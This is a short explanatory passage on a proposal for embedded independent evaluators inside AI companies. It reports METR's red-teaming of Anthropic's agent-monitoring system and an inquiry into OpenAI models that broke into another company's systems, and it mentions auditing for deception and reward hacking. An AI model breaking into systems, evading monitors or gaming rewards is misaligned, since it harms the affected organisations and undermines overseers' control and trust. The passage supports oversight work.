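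Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. In the first assessment, in March 2026, one employee of the evaluation organization METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

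Neither assessment examined how a model had developed. The proposal would have evaluators check for deception and reward hacking throughout a model's lifecycle, with access to training environments and internal models. They would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's commitment is to an ongoing arrangement.

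A series of checkpoints with its training data would reveal much about how a company builds its models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site evaluators may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than remote ones, because they are likely to see more sensitive information. They suggest supervising the evaluators, limiting what information they can take away and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts. But working on site allows stronger physical security around the systems that evaluators use. To study circuits with this access, evaluators would need the company to keep enough early checkpoints and let them run ablations. To test when an intervention works, they would also need the right to resume training from a checkpoint.
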